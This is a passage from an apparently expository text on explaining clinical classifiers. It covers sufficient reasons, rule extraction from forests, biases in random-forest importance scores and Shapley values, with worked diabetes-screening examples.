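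A feature may be absent from a tree and still predict the disease. The copied glucose test from the previous section is exactly as predictive as the original, but once the tree has split on one, the other cannot divide the resulting groups any further. Stopping rules also exclude useful features. The small tree that uses only glucose and obesity puts people with both findings in a single leaf. Family history would divide them into a group in which 64% have the disease and another in which 40% do, but the first group would contain only 19 of the 1,000 people, so a rule requiring at least 20 people in each leaf would prevent the split.

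The cut-offs in a tree are also easy to misread. The algorithm picks the value that best separates the training patients who reach each question, so a cut-off depends on the sample and the earlier questions, and the same measurement can have different cut-offs in different branches. A clinical cut-off should also account for outcomes, treatment and the harm of missed cases and false alarms, which the impurity calculation does not include. The binarisation study in the previous section used a different criterion, but its wide interval for the glucose cut-off shows how uncertain a data-driven cut-off can be.

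### Sufficient reasons for naive Bayes and forests

Sufficient reasons depend only on a model's decisions, so they apply to other classifiers too. With a 20% threshold, naive Bayes refers the same people as the tree that starts with family history, namely those with high glucose and at least one of the other two findings. The two models therefore have identical sufficient reasons, even though naive Bayes reaches its decisions by adding up weights rather than following paths as the tree does.

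Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, describe how to find a sufficient reason from the naive Bayes sum. The first step is to calculate how far the patient's log-odds are above the threshold. For the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history, the log-odds are −0.405 and the 20% threshold is −1.386, which leaves a margin of 0.981. The next step is to find how much the sum could fall if each feature took its least favourable value:

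- glucose: 1.386 − (−0.754) = 2.140
- obesity: 0.693 − (−0.405) = 1.099, allowing for rounding
- family history: 0, because "no" is already the less favourable answer

The explanation can omit features whose combined possible fall is smaller than the margin. Only family history qualifies, so the sufficient reason is again "high glucose and obesity". Sorting the features by possible fall and keeping only as many of the largest as needed gives a shortest sufficient reason quickly, even with many features.

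These explanations can become long when a data set has more features. On a census data set with 13 features, they averaged 6.8 features. Izza and Marques-Silva shortened explanations of more than four features by allowing exceptions. They required at least 95% of the possible combinations of the remaining features to give the same prediction. This reduced the overall average to 3.9 features.

This percentage counts every combination equally, which can be misleading in screening. In the running example, high glucose leads to a referral in three of the four combinations of obesity and family history, or 75%. But the fourth combination, with neither obesity nor family history, is the most common. The model therefore refers only 96 of the 195 people with high glucose, or 49%, and the explanation would be wrong for the rest.

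Exact explanations are harder to compute for forests than for single trees. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example in which three small trees vote on whether a patient has heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, and the forest predicts heart disease by two votes to one. Blocked arteries and chest pain together are a sufficient reason for this prediction, but no single path shows this because their sufficiency depends on how the votes combine. The paper proves that even checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is computationally hard for forests, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every forest.

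Their method uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It gives the solver the forest, the patient's values and the statement that the forest reaches a different decision. These contradict each other, so the solver finds no solution. The method then tries removing each of the patient's values in turn and keeps only those needed for the contradiction, which together form a sufficient reason. For forests of realistic size this usually took a fraction of a second, and on average it was more than ten times faster than a leading approximate method.

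The result is completely faithful to the forest's vote, but it covers one patient at a time and doesn't show how close the vote was. It may also be long. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proposes "majority reasons", which guarantee the votes of enough individual trees to form a majority. These still guarantee the forest's decision, but they can include unnecessary conditions. A set of features can fix the decision without fixing which trees vote for it, because different trees may make up the majority for different patients.

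### Extracting rules from a forest

Rule extraction is meant to replace thousands of paths with something short enough to read. The simplest approach is a surrogate tree. The developer takes a set of patients and trains a single tree to predict the forest's output for each one instead of the diagnosis. The surrogate tree covers every patient, but its predictions may differ from the forest's, and it is as unstable as other trees.

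Overall agreement is a poor measure of faithfulness when most people are not referred. Suppose a forest makes the same decisions as the tree that starts with family history, and refers 96 of every 1,000 people. A rule that referred nobody would agree with the forest for 90% of people. If a developer instead imitates the forest with the single rule "refer people with high glucose and obesity", agreement rises to 97%, but the rule still misses 32 of the 96 people the forest refers, all of whom have high glucose and a family history but not obesity.

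Born-again trees can avoid this loss. The exact version of the method searches for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as the forest for every possible patient. However, this tree may be too large to read, and the search can be slow. The tree's paths can also contain redundant conditions, as happens in every tree that makes the running example's decisions.

Other methods select rules instead of building a new tree. A program called inTrees takes the forest's paths and the training data, removes conditions that hardly affect each rule's accuracy, and arranges the best rules in an ordered list. The first rule that matches a patient determines the prediction, and patients who match no rule get a default prediction. The list is a new classifier that can disagree with the forest. Its rules are also less simple than they look, because each one applies only to patients who matched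 none of the rules above it.

RuleFit starts with a boosted ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It turns every path into a yes-or-no feature and fits a logistic regression that gives most of these features a weight of zero. The result is a weighted list of rules, so a patient's score is a sum, as in naive Bayes. According to Bénard and colleagues, the lists tend to be long and complex, and rerunning RuleFit on the same data can produce quite different rules because growing the trees involves chance.

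SIRUS, developed by Bénard and colleagues, selects rules for stability. It grows a forest in which each measurement has only a few possible cut-offs, typically the nine values that divide the patients into ten equal groups, so exactly the same rule can appear in many trees. SIRUS keeps the rules that appear most often and averages their outputs. It produced seven rules from data on Titanic passengers. One gives women in first or second class a 95% chance of survival and everyone else 25%.

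The researchers repeated the process on ten overlapping parts of the Titanic data, and any two runs shared five or six of their seven rules on average. The rules had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a random forest that needed about 10,000 operations per prediction. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outcomes and reports accuracy similar to that of leading rule methods, with shorter and more stable lists.

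The rules cover everyone, because each rule has one output for people who meet its conditions and another for people who do not. But SIRUS does not reproduce the forest's predictions, and averaging can make the scores too moderate. If SIRUS kept only the three one-feature rules in the running example, a patient with all three findings would score 22%, the average of 31%, 18% and 18%, although 64% of such patients are cases.

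### Translated rules for diabetes

In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) extract rules from a transformer, a type of neural network, instead of a forest. Their study shows how a readable rule can perform well without being a faithful explanation. The transformer converts each patient's features into a list of 16 to 128 numbers, and a decision tree finds rules in those numbers. Nobody can interpret a rule such as "the fifth number is above 0.44". The method therefore translates it by identifying the five original features that most influence the numbers in the rule, and fitting a tree with two levels of questions to predict which patients the rule covers.

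The study used six data sets, three of them about diabetes. It compared the translated rules with rules from a tree trained directly on the original features. The table gives the average AUROC, which for a single yes-or-no rule is the mean of its sensitivity and specificity.

| Data set | Records | Rules from original features | Transformer rules | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
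| US health survey, diabetes | 253,680 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Hospital readmission of people with diabetes | 101,766 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The translated rules performed much better than the original rules. In one example from the health survey, the transformer rule had an AUROC of 0.55, while its translation, "BMI above 30 and high blood pressure", had 0.76. This gap means the two rules must disagree about at least 21% of the people with diabetes or at least 21% of those without it. The translation may be a useful rule, but it describes the original poorly. The study compares the accuracy of the two kinds of rule but doesn't report how often they agree.

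Lotfian Delouee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the transformer's ability to combine many features, but the translated rules' broader coverage may be a simpler explanation. Translated rules applied to 15–40% of test patients and transformer rules to only 5–15%, and a rule that covers few people usually misses many cases. When fitting each translation, the method also gave the patients covered by the transformer rule the same total weight as all the others, which can favour broader rules. The study did not include a two-level tree fitted directly to the diagnoses, with cases and non-cases given equal total weight, which would have been a better test of whether the transformer helped. It also used test patients to choose the features for each translation and relied on a single split of the data, without significance tests.

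For the Pima data, one translated rule predicts diabetes when glucose is above 127.5 mg/dL and BMI is above 29.8. Glucose in this dataset was measured two hours into a glucose tolerance test, for which the diagnostic cut-off is 200 mg/dL. The paper describes the rule's values as consistent with clinical screening thresholds, but the similarity between 127.5 and the diagnostic cut-off for fasting glucose, 126 mg/dL, is a coincidence.

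### The case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. In Lotfian Delouee and colleagues' summary of her argument, such explanations are always approximate and may misrepresent how the model reaches its output. The translated diabetes rules are a good example of this kind of explanation, whereas a clinician who reads a short tree or rule list is reading the model itself.

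Readable models also make some mistakes easier to find. One of the study's translated rules predicts heart disease when a patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression is at most 1.4. ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate poor blood flow during exercise. A high maximum heart rate and little ST depression are normally reassuring, so a cardiologist would suspect that the outcome labels were reversed. This error would be much harder to notice in a transformer or a forest.

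How much accuracy a simpler model loses depends on the data. The Titanic rules had an AUROC 0.04 lower than a forest's, whereas naive Bayes often matched more complex models in the binarisation study. A developer can measure this difference before deciding whether a forest is worth its extra complexity.

Izza and colleagues argue that even readable trees need explanations. If interpretability means having short explanations, they argue, trees should not count as interpretable, because their paths can be much longer than necessary. They show that such redundancy is common, but they did not test readers, so the study does not show how often it misleads clinicians. Defining interpretability by length also leaves out other advantages of a tree, such as being able to inspect all of its decisions at once.

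The objection is also easier to answer for trees than for forests, because software can remove redundant conditions from a path almost instantly. But Rudin's criticism of approximate explanations does not apply to a sufficient reason found for a forest by a SAT solver, because that reason is exact. Instability remains a problem for readable trees. A clinic that retrains its tree on slightly different data may give the same patient the same decision for a different stated reason, and both versions will be equally easy to read.

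## Random-forest importance rankings and their biases

A random forest may contain hundreds of trees, so studies usually summarise it by ranking its features. Most rankings use one of two scores. Impurity importance adds up how well each feature's splits separated cases from non-cases in the training data. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls after shuffling one feature's values, as in the heart-disease forest. Both are global explanations, and both can rank a useless feature near the top.

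### Impurity importance

Suppose a tree is about to split a node, or group, of 100 people, 20 of whom are cases. The node's Gini impurity is 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.320. A split on glucose divides the node into a group of 30 people with 15 cases and a group of 70 people with 5 cases. Their impurities are 0.500 and 0.133, which average 0.243 when weighted by group size. The split therefore lowers impurity by 0.077.

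This drop counts in proportion to the share of the tree's patients who reach the node. In a tree grown on 1,000 people, it adds 0.1 × 0.077 = 0.0077 to glucose's total. For a forest of B trees,

importance of feature k = (1/B) × sum, over every node in every tree that splits on k, of (people at the node / people in the tree) × (drop in impurity)

The table applies this formula to a forest of two trees from the running example: the small tree that uses glucose and obesity, and the tree that starts with family history.

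| Feature | Small tree | Tree starting with family history | Average | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 0.0209 | 0.0217 | 0.0213 | 78% |
| Obesity | 0.0050 | 0.0029 | 0.0040 | 15% |
| Family history | 0 | 0.0038 | 0.0019 | 7% |

Obesity and family history each have a likelihood ratio of 2, but obesity's importance score is twice as high, partly because the small tree never uses family history. The scores reflect how these two trees used the features.

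### Why noise can rank highly

A split cannot raise the average impurity of the training patients, so even a split that only fits a chance pattern adds to its feature's score. A feature with many distinct values offers more cut-offs, and so more chances to fit such a pattern. For example, a node deep in a tree might hold four people, one of them a case. If the feature is a random number for each person, a cut-off can isolate the case whenever the case has the highest or lowest number, which happens half the time. If the feature is a coin toss for each person, the split isolates the case only when the other three people all have the opposite result, which happens one time in eight.

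Deep trees have many nodes this small. In the running example, splitting on all three features as far as possible lowers impurity from 0.180 to 0.149, a drop of 0.031. If the clinic also recorded a random number for each patient, and the tree kept splitting on it until no leaf mixed cases with non-cases, the random number would be credited with the remaining drop of 0.149. It would rank first, with almost five times the combined score of the three real features.

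Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, demonstrated the problem with five features unrelated to the outcome, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Across 1,000 simulated data sets of 120 observations each, average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. A ranking of clinical features could similarly place a laboratory measurement above a yes-or-no question for reasons unrelated to disease.

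Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a limit on the size of this bias. (MDI stands for mean decrease in impurity, another name for impurity importance.) With n people, p features, trees at most d levels deep and at least m people in each leaf,

expected total importance of all noise features ≤ C × d × log(np) / m

where C is a constant. Deeper trees and more features give the algorithm more groups in which to find a lucky split, while larger leaves make lucky differences smaller. If the depth stays the same, raising the minimum leaf size from 5 to 50 cuts the limit to a tenth. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of one another and of the relevant features, which is rarely true of clinical records.

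The same paper shows how to remove much of the bias. Each split adjusts the predicted risk. In the small tree, the glucose split raises it from 10% to 31% for people with high glucose and lowers it to 5% for everyone else. Multiplying each person's adjustment by their outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case) and averaging gives 0.060 × 0.208 − 0.040 × 0.050 = 0.0104. This is half of glucose's impurity importance in that tree, and the factor of two comes only from how Gini impurity is defined. Impurity importance therefore measures how well a feature's adjustments match the outcomes, but it is calculated on the same patients used to train the tree.

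Li and colleagues' measure, MDI-oob, checks the adjustments on each tree's out-of-bag patients, the roughly one-third left out of its random sample. A noise feature's adjustments then tend to average to zero. Recalculating the impurity drops themselves on out-of-bag patients does not work, because those drops still cannot be negative. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, had developed a different correction that takes almost no longer to compute than the ordinary score.

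Li and colleagues compared these measures on simulated data with 1,000 observations and 50 features, of which five affected the outcome. The five came from the ten features with the fewest distinct values, which is the hardest case for impurity importance. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 40 runs. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a relevant feature ranks above a noise feature.

| Measure | Deep trees (leaves of 1 or more) | Shallow trees (leaves of 100 or more) |
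|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity drops recalculated out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Nembrini and colleagues' correction | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With deep trees, ordinary impurity importance nearly reversed the correct order. Permutation importance did no better than chance, which Li and colleagues attribute to the forest's low accuracy, because shuffling even a relevant feature does little to worsen predictions that are already poor. MDI-oob also performed poorly with deep trees when the outcome was a very noisy number instead of a category, with an AUROC of 0.52.

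### Permutation importance

The original version of permutation importance uses out-of-bag patients, so that no tree is tested on patients it learned from. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, set out the calculation:

1. For one tree, find the share of its out-of-bag patients whom it classifies correctly.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among those patients and leave everything else unchanged.
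3. Classify the patients again with the same tree, and subtract the new share from the old one.
4. Repeat for every tree and average the differences. A tree that never uses the feature contributes zero.

Among 1,000 out-of-bag patients who match the running example, the tree that starts with family history refers 42 cases and 54 non-cases at a 20% referral threshold, so it classifies 888 people correctly. Shuffling glucose leaves 195 people with a high result, but the result is no longer related to disease. On average, the tree now refers about 14 cases and 70 non-cases and classifies 843 people correctly. Glucose's importance is the drop in accuracy, 4.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives 1.1 points for obesity and 0.7 for family history.

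Shuffling a noise feature is as likely to improve predictions as to worsen them, so having more categories does not systematically inflate a feature's permutation importance. In the 2007 simulation with five useless features, average permutation importance was close to zero for all of them. However, the importance of the feature with 20 categories varied most from run to run, so that feature could still rank first by chance in a single data set.

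### Correlated features and impossible patients

Shuffling a feature can create patients who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the importance calculation depend on predictions for pregnant men. The training data contain no such patients, so the forest must extrapolate.

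The copied glucose test has the same problem. Suppose the forest's trees split only on glucose, half of them using the original test and half the copy. Shuffling the original gives some patients one high result and one normal result. Half the trees give these patients a risk of 31% and the other half 5%, so the forest's score is 18%. This score can't be checked against real patients, because their two results always match.

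In this forest, each copy also looks less important than glucose is. Half the trees don't use the shuffled test, so each score changes by only half as much as it would with a single test. If the developer measures importance by squared error in the score instead of by accuracy, each copy gets a quarter of the importance a single glucose test would have. A reader could then dismiss both tests, even though the forest depends entirely on glucose. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a similar result from a gene study of prostate cancer, where features could seem unimportant because different combinations of them supported the same prediction.

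Correlation between features can also inflate their importance scores. Hooker and Mentch simulated outcomes as a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had the same weight. When all ten were independent, a random forest, a neural network and a linear model ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked the two above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. The linear model still ranked the features correctly under the same shuffling. The error therefore comes from how flexible models extrapolate to shuffled data.

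Part of the inflation can arise earlier, while the trees grow. In the 2008 simulation by Strobl and colleagues, one feature had no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.9 with two influential features. When the algorithm could choose among several features, it used this one for first splits more often than features that were as influential as those two but uncorrelated with the rest. Later splits removed most of the advantage. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* cites another study with an apparently opposite result, in which forests preferred uncorrelated features across all splits combined unless the effects were large. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the type of forest and the strength of the effects, so a developer cannot correct it just by lowering the scores of correlated features.

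Whether a high score for a feature with no effect of its own is an error depends on the question. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals where more patients have complications after surgery and more patients die. The association disappears among equally ill patients, because hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both. The complication rate is therefore a useful predictor when the severity of illness is unknown, but adds little once it is known. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* accordingly describes such a high score as "not outright wrong", though users of regression models may not expect it.

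### What each remedy measures

The alternatives to the two standard scores answer different questions, and some of them describe a different model from the one the clinic uses.

| Method | Question it answers | Model it describes |
|---|---|---|
| MDI-oob | Do the feature's splits predict outcomes in people the tree has not seen? | The original forest |
| Conditional permutation | How much does the forest use information that only this feature provides? | The original forest |
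| Dropping and refitting | Could a forest predict as well without this feature? | A new forest |
| MDI+ | How well does this feature's part of an improved forest predict outcomes? | A modified forest |
| Local sample weighting | Which features matter once their correlations have been reduced? | A modified forest |
| TRIP | Did extrapolation distort the ordinary permutation score? | The original forest |

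Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among patients who are similar on the features correlated with it. Strobl and colleagues form these groups from the forest's splits. For the copied glucose test, everyone in a group has the same result, so shuffling changes nothing and each copy scores zero. These scores correctly show that no copy adds unique information, but they would be a poor reason to stop measuring glucose.

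Dropping a feature and training a new forest also gives each copy a score of zero, because the other copy takes its place. Hooker and Mentch found that conditional permutation, refitting without the feature and refitting with shuffled values all ranked the features in nearly the same order. Because all three methods reduced the scores of correlated features, Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing features in pairs. Removing both glucose tests would show how much the forest depends on glucose. The choice of method can matter with real data too. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when the forest was retrained after shuffling.

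*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) extends impurity importance with a method called MDI+. The paper shows that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression on its splits, and that a feature's impurity importance is proportional to the share of variation in the training outcomes that its own splits explain. This gives another explanation of the bias. In a tree whose splits are fixed in advance, noise in the outcome adds an average of σ²/n to a feature's score for each split on that feature, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so the scores of features with more splits are inflated more.

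MDI+ adds each feature's original values to the regression, shrinks the weights to limit overfitting and tests the predictions on people left out of the fit. In simulations that combined real patient, gene and other biological measurements with invented outcomes, it often identified the relevant features more than 10% better than the next-best method. Agarwal and colleagues then predicted breast-cancer subtypes from 5,000 genes in 1,083 people. Across 32 random splits of the data, fewer distinct genes appeared in the top ten with MDI+ than with any other method, and the modified forest was 88.4% accurate, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary one. If a clinic already uses an ordinary forest, MDI+ would explain a different model from the one in use.

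Local sample weighting changes how the forest grows by giving patients different weights at each node, so that the feature under consideration is less correlated with the others before the algorithm judges its splits. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), who propose the method in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, begin with a case in which ordinary impurity importance ranks three noise features above the two features that determine the outcome. Those two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Each noise feature has a correlation of 0.8 with both, and ranks higher because it carries information about both.

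Fröhlich and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each combination of settings and measured how well the scores separated relevant features from noise, where 1 is perfect. In the best case, with 5,000 observations and 100 features with three values each, the result rose from 0.417 to 0.999. With only 500 observations, it stayed at 0.417. With continuous features and 5,000 observations, it reached 0.656. Predictive performance on ordinary test data hardly changed. The simulations all used numerical outcomes, so they do not show how well the method works for a diagnosis.

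*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) tests whether shuffling a feature has forced the forest to extrapolate, without changing the importance scores. It measures how far each shuffled patient lies from the training patients in the same leaves, then compares this distance with the distance after shuffling a feature made of random numbers, which the developer added before training. A small p-value means that shuffling the real feature moved patients further from the data than shuffling the random one did, so the real feature's permutation importance may be unreliable.

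In simulations with 500 observations and eight features, the TRIP test gave p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002 for two features with a correlation of 0.75, and median p-values well above 0.5 for independent features. Results were less clear for a correlation of 0.25. TRIP also detected two features that were uncorrelated but completely dependent, like the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle. In data sets of 50 to 150 observations, the test became less sensitive as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, because distances between observations all look similar when there are many features. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining features into a few groups first, so the importance scores then apply to the groups.

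### What a ranking leaves out

Importance scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, as the heart-disease forest illustrated. A partial dependence plot can show this direction by setting one feature to each of its values in turn and averaging the forest's predictions. However, Hooker and Mentch warn that it also uses impossible combinations of values when features are correlated.

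Importance rankings can also hide interactions between features. For example, a condition might occur in everyone with exactly one of two independent findings, each present in half the population, and in no one else. Neither finding predicts the condition alone, so a tree gains nothing from splitting on the first, but then splitting on the other separates people with and without the condition perfectly. Impurity importance is therefore assigned entirely to the feature used second. Permutation importance is high for both features because shuffling either one ruins the predictions, but neither measure shows that the features matter only in combination.

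A ranking usually comes without any measure of uncertainty. Some software divides permutation importance by its standard error, which makes it look like a statistical test. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of this scaled score in the standard forest program because it depends on the number of trees, which a developer can increase without collecting data from new patients. Agarwal and colleagues leave a significance test for MDI+ to future work. Their study of cancer-drug responses also shows how much a feature's rank can depend on the method. MDM2, a gene known to predict response to the drug Nutlin-3, ranked 17th by MDI+, 22nd by MDI-oob, 30th by a method based on Shapley values, 35th by impurity importance and 53rd by permutation importance. The rankings from MDI-oob and permutation importance, the two methods that test features only on out-of-bag patients, also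 changed more than the others when the training data changed, so reducing bias in this way can make a ranking less stable.

A high rank does not show that a feature improves referrals. Standard permutation importance is based on the number of correct classifications, and a forest usually classifies by majority vote, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The next table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the tree that starts with family history.

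| Threshold | High glucose | Obesity | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% every feature scores zero, because no leaf has a risk that high, so the tree refers nobody. At 10% only glucose matters, because it alone decides every referral. Even at the clinic's own threshold, accuracy weights a missed case and an unnecessary referral equally, whereas using a 20% threshold means accepting up to four unnecessary referrals to find one case.

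The clinic can judge whether recording obesity is worthwhile by comparing referrals with and without it. If a model refitted without obesity estimated risks correctly from glucose and family history, it would refer everyone with high glucose at the 20% threshold. Per 1,000 people, it would find 60 cases instead of 42 but make 135 unnecessary referrals instead of 54. That is 4.5 more unnecessary referrals for each extra case, slightly more than the clinic accepts, so recording obesity improves referrals a little.

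## Shapley values for the three classifiers

Unlike importance rankings, Shapley values divide a single patient's prediction among the features, and they work for all three classifiers. The values always add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline, but their sizes depend on how the calculation handles features it treats as unknown and on whether the output being explained is a decision, a probability or log-odds. Charts of the results rarely show these choices.

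### The definition, worked through for a tree

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a payoff among players who earn it together. For a prediction, the players are the patient's features. The features are revealed one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the model's expected output. That change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

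Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. This rule v is the value function. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum, over every set S that excludes i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Only this way of sharing satisfies all four of the following axioms, as Lemaire and colleagues explain:

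- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the patient's output and the expected output when nothing is known.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

The tree that starts with family history refers people who have high glucose and either a family history or obesity. Its output is 1 for a referral and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent in the population, with frequencies of 0.195 for high glucose, 0.22 for family history and 0.275 for obesity. Before any feature is known, the expected output is 0.195 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.725) = 0.08. The table shows the credit in each order for the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history.

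| Order of revealing | High glucose | Obesity | No family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, obesity, family history | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Glucose, family history, obesity | 0.35 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| Obesity, glucose, family history | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Obesity, family history, glucose | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Family history, glucose, obesity | 0.22 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Family history, obesity, glucose | 0.81 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
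| Average (Shapley value) | 0.56 | 0.40 | −0.04 |

Together with the starting value of 0.08, the three Shapley values add up to 1, a referral.

The patient's path through the tree lists the same three conditions but not the size or direction of their effects. The Shapley values give both, and they correctly show that the lack of a family history counts against a referral. But they do not show that this condition is redundant. Its value of −0.04 comes entirely from orders in which family history is revealed before glucose or obesity.

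A feature's value also depends on the patient's other findings. Someone with all three findings gets 0.65 for glucose and only 0.13 each for obesity and family history, because either of those two would have been enough alongside high glucose. Obesity's value is lower here because it shares credit with family history, not because it has become less important to the tree.

### What to assume about unknown features

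Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in an explanation based on Shapley values. The two main versions are

marginal: v(S) = average of f(patient's values for S, other people's values for the rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f among people who share the patient's values for S

where f is the model's output. The marginal version, also called interventional, fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The conditional version takes account of what the known features reveal about the others.

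The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent but can differ sharply when features are correlated. Suppose a tree refers everyone whose first glucose test is high and does not use the copied test. For a patient with high glucose, the marginal version gives 0.81 to the first test and zero to the unused copy. The conditional version gives each test 0.40, because either result is enough to predict the referral.

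*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) calls marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". A clinic that wants to know which inputs its software used therefore needs marginal values, but these, like shuffling, can require predictions for patients who could not exist.

A third version replaces unknown features with those of one reference patient. Compared with someone who has none of the three findings, the example patient gets 0.5 for glucose, 0.5 for obesity and zero for family history. With the same model and example patient, the values change to 0.83, 0.33 and −0.17 if the reference patient has only a family history.

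### Naive Bayes: a simple formula

On the log-odds scale, a naive Bayes prediction is the prior log-odds plus one weight of evidence for each feature. While a feature is unknown, the marginal version uses its average weight in the population. Revealing the feature replaces this average with the patient's own weight. The change is the same in every order, because each term depends on only one feature. Averaging over the orders therefore leaves it unchanged:

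φᵢ = wᵢ − population average of wᵢ

For glucose, the population average is 0.195 × 1.386 + 0.805 × (−0.754) = −0.336.

| Finding | Weight of evidence | Population average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 1.386 | −0.336 | 1.72 |
| Obesity | 0.693 | −0.103 | 0.80 |
| No family history | −0.288 | −0.072 | −0.22 |

The starting value, or baseline, is −2.71, the prior log-odds plus the three averages. Adding the Shapley values gives −0.41, or a probability of 40%, as before. The baseline corresponds to a probability of 6%, below the prevalence of 10%, because averaging log-odds is not the same as averaging probabilities.

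Lemaire and colleagues derived this formula for a version of naive Bayes that puts a multiplier on each weight, and the same multiplier applies to the Shapley value. The calculation took less than 10 seconds for all 48,842 people in a census data set. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose program that estimates Shapley values by running the model on many altered inputs, took about 12 seconds for one person in a data set of 690.

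For each feature, the Shapley value and the weight of evidence differ only by a fixed amount. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, point out that the difference between any two patients is therefore the same on both measures. The two measures also usually produce similar rankings. Across ten data sets, Lemaire and colleagues found average rank correlations between 0.82 and 1.00.

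The fixed amount can still reverse a feature's sign. In the Gaussian model from the diabetes data, a glucose reading of 128 has a weight of −0.05, which is very slight evidence against diabetes. If 10% of the population had diabetes and readings were distributed as before within each group, the average weight would be −0.38 and the reading's Shapley value would be +0.33. The positive value means that the reading is less reassuring than average, so a clinician would be wrong to take it as evidence for diabetes.

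Shapley values do not correct double counting either. If naive Bayes includes the copied glucose test, the original and the copy each get a Shapley value of 1.72, and the total includes the same evidence twice.

### Dependence and computational hardness

Lemaire and colleagues define the value function as a conditional average but calculate it from each feature's overall frequency, which gives the marginal version. Their justification, that naive Bayes assumes features are independent within each class, is insufficient because the class is unknown in screening. Without the class, the features are dependent, as glucose and obesity are in the running example. Lemaire and Clérot state explicitly that the average uses each feature's overall distribution.

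With only three features, the conditional values are easy to calculate from the running example's frequencies. They are 1.75 for glucose, 0.82 for obesity and −0.27 for the lack of a family history, compared with marginal values of 1.72, 0.80 and −0.22. The differences are small because the findings are only weakly correlated.

Conditional values can become infeasible to compute when there are many features. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that computing them is NP-hard when the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, even if the model simply returns the value of one variable. The difficulty comes from the dependence between features. The result does not contradict Lemaire and colleagues' fast formula, which computes marginal values.

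The output scale also affects how hard Shapley values are to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing them for naive Bayes probabilities is #P-hard, even with independent features. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, and no fast method is known. On the log-odds scale, the naive Bayes output is a sum of one term per feature, so its average is the sum of the terms' averages. This shortcut doesn't work for probabilities, because the effect of each feature on the probability depends on all the others.

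### Explaining a decision, a probability or log-odds

At a 20% threshold, naive Bayes refers the same people as the tree that starts with family history. Marginal Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so the two models get the same values for the referral decision. The next table gives Shapley values for the example patient's naive Bayes result on three scales, treating the features as independent throughout.

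| Output explained | Baseline | High glucose | Obesity | No family history | Patient's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.71 | +1.72 | +0.80 | −0.22 | −0.41 |
| Probability, in percentage points | 9.7 | +22.6 | +11.3 | −3.6 | 40.0 |
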